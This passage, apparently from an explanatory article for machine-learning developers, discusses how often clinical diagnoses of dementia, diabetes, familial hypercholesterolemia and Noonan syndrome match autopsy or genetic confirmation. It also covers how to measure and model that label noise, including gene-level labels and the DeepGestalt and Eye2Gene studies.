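| Motor neuron disease | 10 | 100% (69–100%) | 97.8% | 50.0% |
| Multiple system atrophy | 37 | 83.8% (68–94%) | 98.8% | 86.1% |
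| Alzheimer's disease | 132 | 77.3% (69–84%) | 89.5% | 75.0% |
| Lewy body disease | 104 | 74.0% (65–82%) | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Progressive supranuclear palsy | 77 | 67.5% (56–78%) | 97.9% | 86.7% |
| Frontotemporal lobar degeneration | 47 | 53.2% (38–68%) | 95.3% | 56.8% |
| Corticobasal degeneration | 20 | 35.0% (15–59%) | 97.7% | 41.2% |
| Argyrophilic grain disease | 6 | 0% (0–46%) | 100% | No such diagnoses |

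(The paper prints 77.0% as the sensitivity for Lewy body disease, but its counts and interval imply 77 of 104, or 74.0%.)

The high score for Huntington's disease is expected, because the disease has a single known gene and a definitive genetic test. Corticobasal degeneration, a rare disease of the protein tau, can look like several other conditions. Doctors recognised only 7 of the 20 cases, and 10 of the 17 people they diagnosed with it had something else. Specificity was still 97.7%. When a disease is rare, nearly everyone in the study is a true negative, so specificity stays high even if most of the positive labels are wrong.

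Across all nine diseases, correct diagnoses total 326 of 455, or 72%. Few developers would find that average useful, because it doesn't reflect the rate for either Huntington's disease or corticobasal degeneration.

The study's scoring rules also overstate the doctors' accuracy. If a patient had received several diagnoses, Vöglein and colleagues counted the correct one if any doctor had ever made it, and used the last diagnosis only if all of them were wrong. A patient whose records listed Parkinson's disease, then Alzheimer's disease, then progressive supranuclear palsy would count as correctly diagnosed if the brain showed any of the three. This raises the predictive values as well as the sensitivities, because it discards the patient's other, wrong diagnoses. A dataset usually holds one diagnosis from one date, but in this study the correct diagnosis came on average about eight months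 after the first one.

The study also left out people whose main finding at autopsy was vascular disease, so the 34 could not include anyone whose vascular dementia had been mistaken for Alzheimer's. On the other hand, all the autopsies took place between 1993 and 2017, before biomarkers for these diseases came into wide use, and Vöglein and colleagues think diagnosis may be more accurate now.

### Several error rates from one database

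The American research centers that contribute to NACC have a much larger collection of autopsies. Trudel, Therriault and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior cortical atrophy and logopenic variant primary progressive aphasia are more specific*, studied 6,363 people with dementia from its database. At their last visit, an average of 22 months before death, 4,557 had a diagnosis of probable Alzheimer's disease.

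How many of those diagnoses were correct depends on how much pathology counts as Alzheimer's disease. Trudel and colleagues applied four thresholds to the same patients. The most lenient required at least moderately dense neuritic plaques and tau tangles at stage three or higher of six, and gave a positive predictive value of 80%. The strictest required frequent plaques and tangles at stage five or six, and gave 58%.

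Under the lenient threshold, 69% of all the dementia patients had Alzheimer's disease, so a doctor who diagnosed every patient with it would have been right 69% of the time. Under the strict threshold, that doctor would have been right 48% of the time. The clinical diagnosis improved on these baselines by only 10 to 12 percentage points. A label with a predictive value of 80% can still carry little information if the disease is very common in the dataset.

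The error rate also depends on age at onset. Of the 4,557 people with probable Alzheimer's disease, 919 (20.2%) had too little Alzheimer pathology to meet the lenient threshold. The share was 6.9% (75 of 1,089) among people whose symptoms began before 65 and 23.8% (805 of 3,385) among those with later onset. Older people more often have other brain diseases that cause memory loss, so the same symptoms are weaker evidence of Alzheimer's in them.

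Of another 83 people with no recorded age at onset, 39 (47%) lacked sufficient Alzheimer pathology, based on subtracting the two age groups from the total. The group is small and the paper does not discuss it, but developers who routinely drop or fill in incomplete records should check whether those records have worse labels than the rest.

Unusual symptoms can make an Alzheimer's diagnosis more reliable. Patients with posterior cortical atrophy mainly lose the ability to interpret what they see, and those with logopenic aphasia struggle to find words and repeat sentences. Depending on the threshold, 81–96% of the 53 patients with posterior cortical atrophy and 80–92% of the 59 with logopenic aphasia had Alzheimer pathology. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

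*Concordance of clinical alzheimer diagnosis and neuropathological features at autopsy* (Gauthreaux, Bonnett and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of NACC data, found 1,854 people with both a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia and the matching pathology, and 204 with the diagnosis but no such pathology. About 10% of the labels were therefore wrong, half the rate that Trudel and colleagues found. The gap could partly reflect differences in who entered each study and in what counted as Alzheimer pathology.

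Gauthreaux and colleagues also found 253 people with Alzheimer pathology whom doctors had not diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. These people had more depression, behavioural problems and signs of parkinsonism (such as stiffness and slow movement) than those with a confirmed diagnosis. The 204 people mistakenly diagnosed with Alzheimer's had milder cognitive impairment. The diagnostic errors are therefore related to symptoms (feature-dependent noise), and a model given the same symptoms could learn to reproduce them.

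An error rate from the literature is therefore usable only together with its pathology threshold and its mix of patients. If the age-specific rates hold in a new clinic where a share *e* of the Alzheimer's patients had early onset, the expected share of wrong labels is

6.9% × *e* + 23.8% × (1 − *e*).

A clinic with equal numbers of early-onset and late-onset patients should expect an error rate of about 15%, while one where a tenth of patients had early onset should expect 22%. A developer who applied the overall rate of 20.2% to a dataset of early-onset patients would overestimate the error almost threefold.

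### São Paulo

Suemoto, Ferretti-Rebustini and colleagues (2017), in *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil*, studied people who had not volunteered for dementia research. They were recruited through a city autopsy service that examines many residents who die of natural causes, and 1,092 families agreed to donate a relative's brain. The donors averaged four years of schooling, compared with about 16 in the NACC sample.

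The paper reports that a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 47% among the 287 people with dementia and complete diagnoses. Its table of counts matches that specificity (73/155) but gives a sensitivity of 78% (103/132), which fits the paper's figure for overall accuracy. Of the 185 people diagnosed with Alzheimer's, 82 had no qualifying Alzheimer pathology, so the positive predictive value was 56%.

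The sensitivity is close to Munich's, but the specificity is about half as high, partly because the team based its diagnoses on interviews held after death. Nobody had followed these people during life. A trained interviewer spent about 40 minutes with a relative or another person who had seen the deceased at least weekly, and a panel of nurses and neurologists, who had not examined the person, later chose a diagnosis from that account. Vascular disease was also common in this population and hard to distinguish from Alzheimer's in an interview. The panel gave an Alzheimer's diagnosis, alone or combined with vascular disease, to 43 of the 74 people whose brains showed only vascular dementia.

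The comparison groups differed too. In Munich, 146 of the 323 people without Alzheimer's had Huntington's disease, motor neuron disease, multiple system atrophy or progressive supranuclear palsy. These diseases often affect movement early, so doctors are less likely to confuse them with Alzheimer's. Everyone in the São Paulo comparison group had dementia. In a dataset from a memory clinic, specificity is likely to be lower than Munich's even if the doctors are equally good.

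Suemoto and colleagues also examined people without dementia. Of 665 donors with normal cognition, 82 (12%) had enough pathology for a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. If the target is Alzheimer pathology with or without symptoms, all 82 are missed cases. When they and the people with questionable dementia are included, the clinical labels identified 103 of 233 people with Alzheimer pathology, and sensitivity falls from 78% to 44%.

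### More than one disease in the same brain

All these calculations require deciding how to count brains that contain several diseases. *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Neuropathology Core* (2024) covers the first 100 autopsies from a large American imaging study that many machine-learning projects use. Clinical diagnosis had 95% sensitivity and 79% specificity for Alzheimer pathology, but 60% of the people with that pathology also had another disease that could cause dementia. In São Paulo, 61 of the 132 people with dementia and Alzheimer pathology met the criteria for at least one other diagnosis.

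The Munich pathologists recorded additional diseases, but the accuracy figures use only each patient's predominant disease. This explains why 10 of the 20 clinical diagnoses of motor neuron disease count as wrong. Nine of those 10 patients had frontotemporal lobar degeneration as their predominant disease, and eight of the nine also had motor neuron disease. If a diagnosis counted as correct whenever the disease was present, 18 of the 20 would be correct, and the positive predictive value would rise from 50% to 90%.

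In the São Paulo study, a brain counted as having Alzheimer's disease even if it also had other diseases. A developer recruiting for a drug trial might instead want patients whose only brain disease is Alzheimer's. Only 54 of the 185 people diagnosed with Alzheimer's met this criterion, so the positive predictive value for this purpose would be 29%, not 56%.

In the NACC data, 98% of the late-onset patients with a mistaken Alzheimer's diagnosis had some vascular damage, and 31% had LATE, a disease of the protein TDP-43 that can cause very similar memory loss in old age. But Trudel and colleagues found that both were even more common in patients whose Alzheimer's diagnosis was correct. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of a mistaken diagnosis were about a third as high in late-onset patients with vascular damage as in those without it. LATE may well have caused the symptoms in some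 of the misdiagnosed patients, but finding it in a brain does not show that it caused the misdiagnosis.

The practical approach is to store each disease as a separate yes-or-no label, with its severity where the pathologist graded it. A developer can later derive a single predominant diagnosis from these labels, but can't recover the separate diseases if only the predominant diagnosis was stored.

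### Diabetes and inherited high cholesterol

Outside dementia, confirming the cause often takes a blood or DNA test rather than an autopsy. Diabetes in young people is a well-measured example. Most young people with diabetes have type 1, in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. A few have monogenic diabetes, which results from a variant in a single gene and often responds better to tablets or needs no drugs at all. Doctors often mistake it for type 1 or type 2.

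The American study *Prevalence, characteristics and clinical diagnosis of maturity onset diabetes of the young* (2013) sequenced three genes in 586 young people with diabetes who still made some insulin and had no islet autoantibodies, which are blood markers of autoimmune diabetes. Of these, 47 had monogenic diabetes, and most of the 47 were taking insulin. Doctors had diagnosed monogenic diabetes in only three of them, a sensitivity of 6% (95% confidence interval about 2–17%).

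In *Population-Based Assessment of a Biomarker-Based Screening Pathway to Aid Diagnosis*, Shields, Shepherd and colleagues (2017) tested people in Britain who had developed diabetes by the age of 30. They found monogenic diabetes in 51 of 1,407 participants, 34 of whom (67%) already had the right diagnosis. The two studies covered different ages and genes, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But much of the difference is probably because the British team chose two areas where local research interest had already led to unusually good detection. The accuracy of labels in those areas is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy elsewhere.

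Shields and colleagues saved money by sequencing only 216 of the 1,365 people without a known genetic cause. Urine and antibody tests had indicated type 1 diabetes in the rest. Their estimate that 3.6% of participants had monogenic diabetes is a minimum because it assumes that none of the people screened out had it. Earlier studies suggest that the two screening tests together miss about 2% of cases.

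Diagnostic errors can also be more common in some ethnic groups than in others. Jones, Knupp and colleagues (2026), in *Precision diagnosis for monogenic diabetes requires ethnicity specific criteria for genetic testing*, studied 1,706 people in Britain who had developed diabetes before age 30. At least 2.1% of White, 2.0% of South Asian and 2.5% of African-Caribbean participants had monogenic diabetes, differences that could be due to chance. But non-White participants with the condition were significantly more likely to be undiagnosed. A model trained on the recorded diagnoses could learn that monogenic diabetes is mainly a disease of White patients.

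The same label can cover different diseases in different countries. Katte, Squires and colleagues (2025), in *Non-autoimmune, insulin-deficient diabetes in children and young adults in Africa*, measured islet autoantibodies in 894 young people in Cameroon, Uganda and South Africa whose doctors had diagnosed type 1 diabetes. They found none in 65.1%. In an American comparison group, 15.1% of Black participants and 9.3% of White participants had none.

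These percentages are not error rates, because antibody tests miss some people with type 1 diabetes. Katte and colleagues therefore also calculated each person's genetic risk of the disease. White Americans without antibodies had almost the same risk as those with them, which suggests that most did have type 1 diabetes. African participants without antibodies had a clearly lower risk than those with them, but they did not resemble people with type 2 diabetes either. Katte and colleagues conclude that many have a separate form of diabetes that does not involve the immune system. If a developer treated every negative antibody test as evidence of a wrong label, they would be roughly right about many of the African participants who tested negative but wrong about most of the White Americans who did.

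Doctors often diagnose familial hypercholesterolemia, an inherited condition that causes very high cholesterol from birth, with a points score that sorts patients into definite, probable, possible and unlikely cases. *Role of Next-Generation Sequencing in Diagnosis of Familial Hypercholesterolemia in Serbia* found a pathogenic variant in 83.9% of definite cases but only 20.0% of probable ones. *Genetic yield of next-generation sequencing for detecting monogenic familial hypercholesterolemia*, a study of heart patients in Uzbekistan, reported such variants in 7 of 15 definite cases and 2 of 16 probable ones. Definite cases were more likely to have a variant in both studies, so a dataset that merges the two grades loses useful information about its labels.

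*Genetic Spectrum of Familial Hypercholesterolemia in Russian North-West Registry* reports a causal variant in 157 of 261 patients (60.2%). As with Noonan syndrome, the lack of such a variant does not refute the diagnosis in the other 40%, so the confirmed share is a lower limit on how often the clinical diagnosis is correct. According to the review *Decoding Primary Hyperlipoproteinemias*, patients without a causal variant may have many small genetic risks acting together, or a variant in a gene that laboratories do not routinely test.

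### Measuring the error in a new dataset

Published rates of agreement between clinical diagnoses and confirmed causes vary so much that developers should measure their own if they can confirm even a few hundred cases. They should fix the target, the reference standard, its threshold and which recorded diagnosis to check before anyone sees a result. That diagnosis should be the one the model will learn from, even if the patient's file contains a better one.

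The next step is to group the records by recorded label and by any feature likely to change the error rate, such as age at onset or hospital, and then draw a random sample from each group. Random selection matters because patients who already have confirmatory tests are often the ones whose doctors were unsure. The people who read the tests should not know the recorded label; in São Paulo, the pathologists made their diagnoses without knowing the person's clinical status. If some sampled patients refuse the test or have died, the developer should report how many and how they differed from the rest.

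In living patients, a brain scan can often take the place of an autopsy. Trudel and colleagues also checked 32 living patients with probable Alzheimer's disease, whose doctors had made the diagnosis without seeing the scans. In 25 (78%), the scans showed both amyloid and tau. That is close to the 80% from autopsies under the lenient threshold, although with so few patients the true figure could be anywhere between about 61% and 89%.

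Sampling by recorded label is convenient but creates a trap. Suppose that a dataset has 2,000 dementia patients, and the developer confirms 150 from each of two strata:

| Recorded label | Records | Sampled | Alzheimer's confirmed in sample | Estimated Alzheimer's cases in all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 600 | 150 | 120 (80%) | 480 |
| Another dementia | 1,400 | 150 | 30 (20%) | 280 |

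The developer sampled a quarter of the Alzheimer's labels but only about a ninth of the others, so the sample contains too few of the missed cases. In the sample, 120 of the 150 people with Alzheimer's have the right label, which overstates sensitivity at 80%. Scaling each stratum up to its full size gives 480/(480 + 280), or 63%. The same scaling raises specificity from 80% to 1,120/(1,120 + 120), or 90%. The predictive values need no correction, since each comes from a single stratum.

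The scaled estimates are less certain than a sample of 300 might suggest. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55–70% for sensitivity and 87–93% for specificity. Most of the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from the 30 missed cases, each of which represents more than nine people in the full dataset. With more strata or more diseases, a bootstrap is easier. It repeatedly resamples the confirmed cases within each stratum, with replacement, and recalculates the estimates. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

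The results go into a noise matrix, a table that gives the probability of each recorded label for each true class. The Munich study selected brains by their pathology and not by their label, so its counts need no scaling:

| True state | Recorded as Alzheimer's | Recorded as something else |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 102/132 = 77.3% (69–84%) | 30/132 = 22.7% (16–31%) |
| Another disease | 34/323 = 10.5% (7–14%) | 289/323 = 89.5% (86–93%) |

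Each row adds up to 100%. For a proportion *p* measured in *n* patients, a quick approximate interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For the Munich sensitivity, this gives 70–84%, almost the same as the exact interval in the table. The shortcut fails when the sample is small or the proportion is near 0% or 100%. For Huntington's disease, where doctors recognised all 22 cases, it gives an interval of 100% to 100%, which would mean that doctors never miss a case. The exact method gives 85–100%. By the same formula, a developer needs about 250 confirmed patients in a group to measure a rate of around 80% to within five percentage points.

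A matrix with more classes also shows which classes are mistaken for which. The one below uses the São Paulo counts for the people with dementia. It omits a few rarer findings, and some rows do not total exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Found at autopsy | People | Alzheimer's | Alzheimer's with vascular disease | Vascular dementia | Lewy body or Parkinson's dementia | Other or undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
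| Alzheimer's only | 71 | 56% | 20% | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| Alzheimer's and another disease | 61 | 52% | 28% | 8% | 3% | 8% |
| Vascular dementia only | 74 | 35% | 23% | 30% | 1% | 11% |
| Lewy body disease only | 14 | 36% | 7% | 14% | 36% | 7% |
| No qualifying disease | 38 | 37% | 11% | 13% | 3% | 37% |

People with only vascular dementia were slightly more likely to be labeled as having Alzheimer's alone (35%) than to receive the correct label (30%). The panel's errors were systematic, and most of them added cases to the Alzheimer's group. The percentages in the Lewy body disease row are based on 14 people, which is too few for a developer to rely on them heavily.

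Methods that correct a model's training or test scores for label noise often take such a matrix as input. A single matrix assumes that everyone with the same true disease has the same chance of each recorded label. The NACC results give good reason to doubt this for Alzheimer's disease, where depression, parkinsonism and severity are each associated with particular errors. If the sample is large enough, the developer should estimate a separate matrix for each important group and compare them. But with only 30 confirmed patients in a group, an observed rate of 80% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 63% to 90%, and the observed rates of two groups can differ by chance alone.

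## Turning a disease name into a gene label

Even when a diagnosis is right, a developer who turns it into a gene label adds a fact that the clinician never recorded. The risk of error depends on how many genes can cause the disease and how often each one is the cause among the patients in the dataset.

### Labelling 100 Noonan patients "PTPN11"

GeneReviews attributes about 50% of Noonan syndrome cases to PTPN11, 10–13% to SOS1, about 8% to LZTR1, 5% each to RAF1 and RIT1, and about 4% to SOS2. KRAS causes less than 5%, and each of the other genes causes fewer. Up to 20% of people who meet the clinical criteria have no identifiable genetic cause. These figures total slightly more than 100%, so the example below assumes that 13% of cases are unexplained.

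Suppose that a developer has 100 correctly diagnosed patients, none of whom has had a genetic test, and labels them all "PTPN11".

| What a full genetic test would find | Patients | The label "PTPN11" is |
|---|---|---|
| PTPN11 | 50 | Right |
| SOS1 | 11 | Wrong |
| LZTR1 | 8 | Wrong |
| RAF1 | 5 | Wrong |
| RIT1 | 5 | Wrong |
| SOS2 | 4 | Wrong |
| KRAS | 2 | Wrong |
| Another known gene | 2 | Wrong |
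| No cause | 13 | Unsupported |

The labels are right for 50 patients and wrong for 37, and no current test could support them for the other 13. If doctors used the labels to choose which children to check for leukaemia, they would check 35 children whose known gene is neither PTPN11 nor KRAS and so gives no reason for the checks.

A model trained on these labels learns to predict "PTPN11" whenever it detects Noonan syndrome. On the 87 patients with a known gene, it would score 57% without identifying any case caused by another gene.

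It also learns a distorted picture of PTPN11 itself. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, is much more common with some Noonan genes than with others. *Update on the Clinical and Molecular Characterization of Noonan Syndrome*, a patient series and review, found it in 10% of patients with PTPN11 variants, 17% with SOS1 and 80% with RAF1. GeneReviews gives 70–75% for RIT1. Applied to the 71 patients with these four genes, and rounded to whole people, the rates give:

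| Gene | Patients | With thickened heart muscle |
|---|---|---|
| PTPN11 | 50 | 5 |
| SOS1 | 11 | 2 |
| RAF1 | 5 | 4 |
| RIT1 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 71 | 15 |

A model trained on confirmed labels could learn that a child with thickened heart muscle is more likely to have a RAF1 or RIT1 variant (8 of 15) than a PTPN11 variant (5 of 15). If it is trained on the guessed labels instead, it learns that 21% of patients labeled PTPN11 have thickened heart muscle, which is about twice the true rate.

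Adding some confirmed cases only partly fixes this. Suppose the developer finds five more patients with confirmed RAF1 variants, four of whom have thickened heart muscle. Of the 19 patients who now have thickened heart muscle, 8 (42%) have RAF1 variants. But only four of them carry the RAF1 label, so the model learns a rate of 21%.

The share of patients with PTPN11 variants also varies between datasets, and was 68.1% in the series above. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Facial Recognition for Noonan Syndrome Using Novel Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, combined 37 patients from a hospital in Guangdong with 90 from published articles, all with genetic confirmation. PTPN11 was the cause in 52% of the published patients but only 32% of the hospital's. RAF1 variants were present in 30% of the hospital's patients, compared with 11% of the published ones. The study came from a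 children's heart department, which probably saw more RAF1 patients because they often have heart disease. Labelling everyone "PTPN11" would have been right for about two-thirds of the patients in the series above but only about a third of the hospital's.

The meaning of "no gene found" also depends on which genes were tested. *New insights on Noonan syndrome's clinical phenotype* reports on 32 patients with Noonan syndrome or a closely related condition. Eight had no identified gene, but six of those eight had been tested only for PTPN11. The right label for those six is "not PTPN11", since any of the other genes could still be responsible. A dataset should therefore list the genes tested as well as the result.

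### Diseases that resemble each other

Noonan syndrome is one of the RASopathies, a family of conditions caused by variants in genes in one cell-signalling pathway. Their symptoms overlap, so a clinician may mistake one for another. Carcavilla, Cambra and colleagues (2023), in *Genotypic Findings in Noonan and Non-Noonan RASopathies*, compared the diagnosis doctors first suspected with the affected gene in 451 Spanish patients with a confirmed RASopathy.

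In one study, doctors had suspected Costello syndrome, alone or among other possibilities, in 19 patients. Labeling them all with the syndrome's gene, HRAS, would have been correct for only two. Of 22 patients with suspected cardiofaciocutaneous syndrome, another RASopathy, 11 had a variant in one of its four usual genes, seven in a classic Noonan gene and four in some other RASopathy gene. These suspicions came from referral forms and were less certain than settled diagnoses. The study also excluded everyone without a confirmed variant, so its figures are not error rates for all patients with these suspected diagnoses.

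The genetic result sometimes changed the name of the disease. Thirteen patients with suspected Noonan syndrome received a final diagnosis of cardiofaciocutaneous syndrome after testing and re-examination. The name can affect treatment, because regulators have approved growth hormone for Noonan syndrome but not for the other RASopathies. If a hospital updates the name after each genetic test, names and genes will match better in its records than they did when doctors had only the symptoms, which is another reason to keep the original diagnosis on record.

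Patients with neurofibromatosis-Noonan syndrome have features of both Noonan syndrome and neurofibromatosis type 1, a condition that causes brown skin patches and nerve tumours. *Prevalence, Type, and Molecular Spectrum of NF1 Mutations* reports that most have a variant in NF1, the neurofibromatosis gene, although the name misleadingly suggests a Noonan gene such as PTPN11. All 11 patients in the Spanish study had an NF1 variant, but this may be partly because the gene was used to choose the final diagnosis. A text-reading program that searched for "Noonan" and filled in "PTPN11" would probably mislabel most patients with the syndrome.

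The same problem arises in Stargardt disease, an eye disease that destroys central vision. Its usual cause is variants in ABCA4, but variants in PRPH2 and PROM1 can produce a very similar retina. Pontikos, Woof and colleagues (2025), in *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene*, call the three "Stargardt phenocopy genes", and their model placed patients with variants in these genes close together when it grouped scans by similarity. When the model had to choose only between ABCA4 and PRPH2, it picked the right gene for 90.8% of the scans. A developer who labelled every Stargardt-like retina "ABCA4" would remove the examples a model needs to learn that distinction. The distinction matters to families because ABCA4 disease is recessive, whereas PRPH2 disease is usually dominant and so much more likely to pass from parent to child.

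### One gene, several diseases

Converting a gene back into a disease name is also unreliable. In *Spectrum of Mutations in PTPN11 in Russian Cohort*, 89 of 105 patients with causative PTPN11 variants had Noonan syndrome and 16 had Noonan syndrome with multiple lentigines (dark, freckle-like spots). The variants behind Noonan syndrome make the gene's protein more active, while those behind the lentigines form mainly reduce its function. Even among Noonan patients, only some PTPN11 variants carry the leukaemia risk, which GeneReviews links to four positions in the protein (61, 71, 72 and 76). Storing the exact variant, rather than only "PTPN11", allows a dataset to supply any of these labels later.

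Treating a gene as a single class can also impair a model when the gene causes diseases that look different. In *PhenoScore*, Dingemans, Hinne and colleagues (2023) built a model that combines a facial photograph with a coded list of clinical features. For each of 40 syndromes, they trained it to separate patients from matched people with other developmental disorders. They kept different diseases of the same gene in separate classes, for genes including SETBP1, SATB1 and DEAF1.

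The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient above a random control, was 0.98 for Schinzel-Giedion syndrome and 0.53, barely better than chance, for the other SETBP1 disorder. The second score may be low because only four patients had that disorder, compared with 13 who had Schinzel-Giedion syndrome. If the two disorders were pooled into one SETBP1 class, however, the 13 would dominate, and a model could score well overall while failing to recognise the other four.

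### Patients with two genetic diagnoses

A few people with neurofibromatosis-Noonan syndrome have variants in both NF1 and PTPN11 (or another Noonan gene). *Prevalence, Type, and Molecular Spectrum of NF1 Mutations* treats them as having two diseases. A label naming only one of the genes would be true but incomplete, and a model trained on it might learn to associate that gene with features of the other disease.

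A laboratory that stops after finding one variant can miss a second. *One NF1 Mutation may Conceal Another* describes six families with more than one relevant variant. In five, relatives with neurofibromatosis had two independent NF1 variants between them, so the gene label "NF1" was right for the family but a single variant could not explain every case. In the sixth, a girl had inherited a complete deletion of NF1 from her mother and also had a variant of uncertain significance in SPRED1. Her brother also had the SPRED1 variant and was diagnosed with Legius syndrome, a SPRED1 disease that resembles neurofibromatosis. A developer who copied the sister's gene label to her brother would probably have mislabeled him. Each affected relative therefore needs a test, at least for the variants already found in the family.

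The model's output layer has to allow for two genes as well. Most classifiers end with a softmax function, which turns a raw score *z* for each gene into a probability:

*p*(gene) = exp(*z* of that gene) / sum of exp(*z*) over all genes.

Because the probabilities always add up to 1, if a child has both NF1 and PTPN11 variants and the model recognises both equally well, neither gene can score above 50%. A separate yes-or-no output for each gene, 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), removes this limit and can give both a probability of 95%. Training such a model requires records that list both genes, and these records are rare.

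### Alternatives to a single gene label

A developer with untested patients does not have to choose one gene for each. One option is to give every patient a probability for each gene. In the Noonan example, the label would be 50% PTPN11, 11% SOS1, 5% RAF1 and so on, with 13% for no known cause. Training then usually minimises the cross-entropy,

−Σ *q*(gene) × log *p*(gene),

where *q* is the probability in the label and *p* is the model's. The sum is smallest when the two match, so the model learns to give RAF1 a 5% chance rather than none.

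The developer can adjust these probabilities for test results. If a patient has tested negative for PTPN11, they remove that gene and rescale the rest, which raises SOS1 from 11% to 11/50, or 22%. GeneReviews reports 16–20% for such patients, so the approximation is reasonable. But if every untested patient has the same probabilities, the model learns nothing about how a RAF1 patient differs from a PTPN11 patient. The probabilities may also be wrong for the hospital's patients, as they would have been in Guangdong.

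Labelling a patient with a set of candidate genes avoids the need for frequencies. The label means only that the cause is one of the listed genes, and some training methods can learn from that. The main danger is a list that is too short. A set containing only the recognised Noonan genes would exclude the correct gene for a child with an NF1 variant and a Noonan-like face. Because the diseases overlap so much, most laboratory RASopathy panels also test SHOC2 and CBL. A panel's gene list is therefore a safer starting point than a textbook's list for one syndrome. The set also needs an entry for "no known gene".

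The third approach is a hierarchy, in which the model predicts the disease first and then the gene:

*P*(gene) = Σ *P*(disease) × *P*(gene given that disease).

Patients with only a clinical diagnosis help train the disease step, and patients with molecular confirmation help train both the disease step and the gene step. Summing over diseases matters because some genes are linked to more than one. Suppose a model gives a child an 80% chance of Noonan syndrome and a 20% chance of cardiofaciocutaneous syndrome, and that BRAF accounts for 2% of Noonan cases and 60% of cardiofaciocutaneous cases (the 60% is invented). The probability of BRAF is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.60, or about 14%. If the model used only its top diagnosis, Noonan syndrome, the probability would be 2%.

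| Form of label | What the developer must know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for each gene | Gene frequencies in similar patients | The frequencies don't fit the hospital |
| Set of candidate genes | Every plausible gene | The true gene is missing |
| Disease, then gene | The diagnosis, plus the gene for some patients | Mistaken diagnoses distort the disease step |

For a dataset that mixes tested and untested patients, the hierarchy is usually the best choice because it uses the diagnosis without guessing the gene. It still requires enough genetically confirmed patients for each gene, and no form of label can compensate if a gene has none.

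### DeepGestalt's Noonan experiment

Experts tried to tell the Noonan genes apart by eye before anyone used a neural network to do it. In *The face of Noonan syndrome*, Allanson, Bohring and colleagues (2010) showed two specialists with long experience of these conditions photographs of 81 people with variants in PTPN11 (32), SOS1 (21), KRAS (17) or RAF1 (11). The specialists found both typical and unusual Noonan faces in every gene group. Allanson and colleagues concluded that the face alone was not enough to predict the gene, although some features might support an educated guess.

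In 2019, Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues tested DeepGestalt on a similar task in *Identifying facial phenotypes of genetic disorders using deep learning*. They collected photographs of Noonan patients with variants in PTPN11, SOS1, RAF1, RIT1 or KRAS from published articles and Face2Gene's database. They trained a version of the model to choose only among those five genes and tested it on 25 held-out images, five per gene. It predicted the right gene for 16 images (64%), compared with an average of 20% for random guessing.

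The test was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%. That is still well above chance, so the faces probably carried some information about the gene. The labels were good but perhaps not perfect, since the paper describes the patients as molecularly diagnosed but its supplement lists one of the 25 as not molecularly confirmed.

The choice of patients made the task easier than it would be in a clinic. All 25 were between 1 and 12 years old, and 21 were under 6. Bruce Gelb, an outside geneticist, told KQED that the patients' young age may have helped the model, because the facial features fade with age. None of the 25 had a variant in LZTR1 or SOS2, and all had a known cause. Gelb also considered it "inconceivable" that a doctor would not order a panel test to find the gene.

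The equal numbers per gene also make the 64% hard to apply elsewhere. In the example of 100 Noonan patients, 73 have a variant in one of the five genes, and for 50 of those the gene is PTPN11. Always guessing PTPN11 would be correct for 68% of the 73. In a real clinic the model might do better or worse than that, depending mainly on how well it recognises PTPN11. Five test images of PTPN11 patients are too few to tell.

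DeepGestalt's main model, which predicts syndromes rather than genes, had weaker labels. Of the 10,953 people in its training data, 58% had no molecular confirmation of their diagnosis. The same was true of 34% of its test set of clinical cases and all of its test set of published photographs, so scores on the two sets measure agreement with different kinds of label.

### Eye2Gene

Eye2Gene provides much stronger evidence that a model can predict genes from appearance, in this case for inherited retinal diseases, which affect about one person in 3,000 and involve more than 270 genes. The evidence is stronger partly because Moorfields Eye Hospital in London had records of thousands of patients whose gene an accredited diagnostic laboratory had confirmed. Pontikos and colleagues took the labels from those laboratory results, not from doctors' impressions of the retina.

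The researchers removed poor-quality images and kept only genes with at least ten remaining patients, which left 3,652 patients and 63 genes. They used 2,451 of these patients for training, 677 for tuning the system and 524 for testing. No family had members in both the test set and either of the other sets, so the model could not score well by recognising a relative's retina.

The system uses three types of scan. Autofluorescence images show the natural glow of the retina, infrared images show its surface and pigment, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) shows its layers in cross-section. The team trained five neural networks for each type. To predict a patient's gene, the system averages the five networks' probabilities for each scan, then across scans of the same type, and then across the three types. During training, mistakes on rare genes counted for more than mistakes on common ones,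 to stop the networks from favouring common genes.

Top-five accuracy, the share of patients whose correct gene is among the five highest-ranked answers, was 83.9% (95% confidence interval 81.7–86.0%) across the 524 Moorfields test patients and 775 from five other centres. Without averaging, a single network given one scan achieved 69–75%, depending on the type of scan.

| Centre | Patients | Genes | Top-five accuracy | Expected from gene mix |
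|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moorfields | 524 | 63 | 77.8% | – |
| Oxford | 390 | 33 | 90.1% | 89.6% |
| Liverpool | 156 | 27 | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| Bonn | 129 | 12 | 87.6% | 90.4% |
| Tokyo | 60 | 24 | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| São Paulo | 40 | 10 | 93.9% | 89.1% |

Models usually do worse at new hospitals, but Eye2Gene did better at four of the five than at Moorfields. The mix of genes explains most of this. The Moorfields test set had to include at least three patients for every gene, so it covered many rare genes, while the other centres' data covered fewer genes. Pontikos and colleagues estimated the accuracy at each centre by multiplying the model's Moorfields accuracy for each gene by that gene's share of the centre's patients, then adding the results. The estimates were within five percentage points of the actual accuracy at every centre. A hospital that knows its gene mix could make the same calculation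 before adopting the model.

The overall figure applies only to patients with a confirmed variant in one of the 63 genes. Doctors at the other centres also chose good-quality images, which may have raised the scores there.

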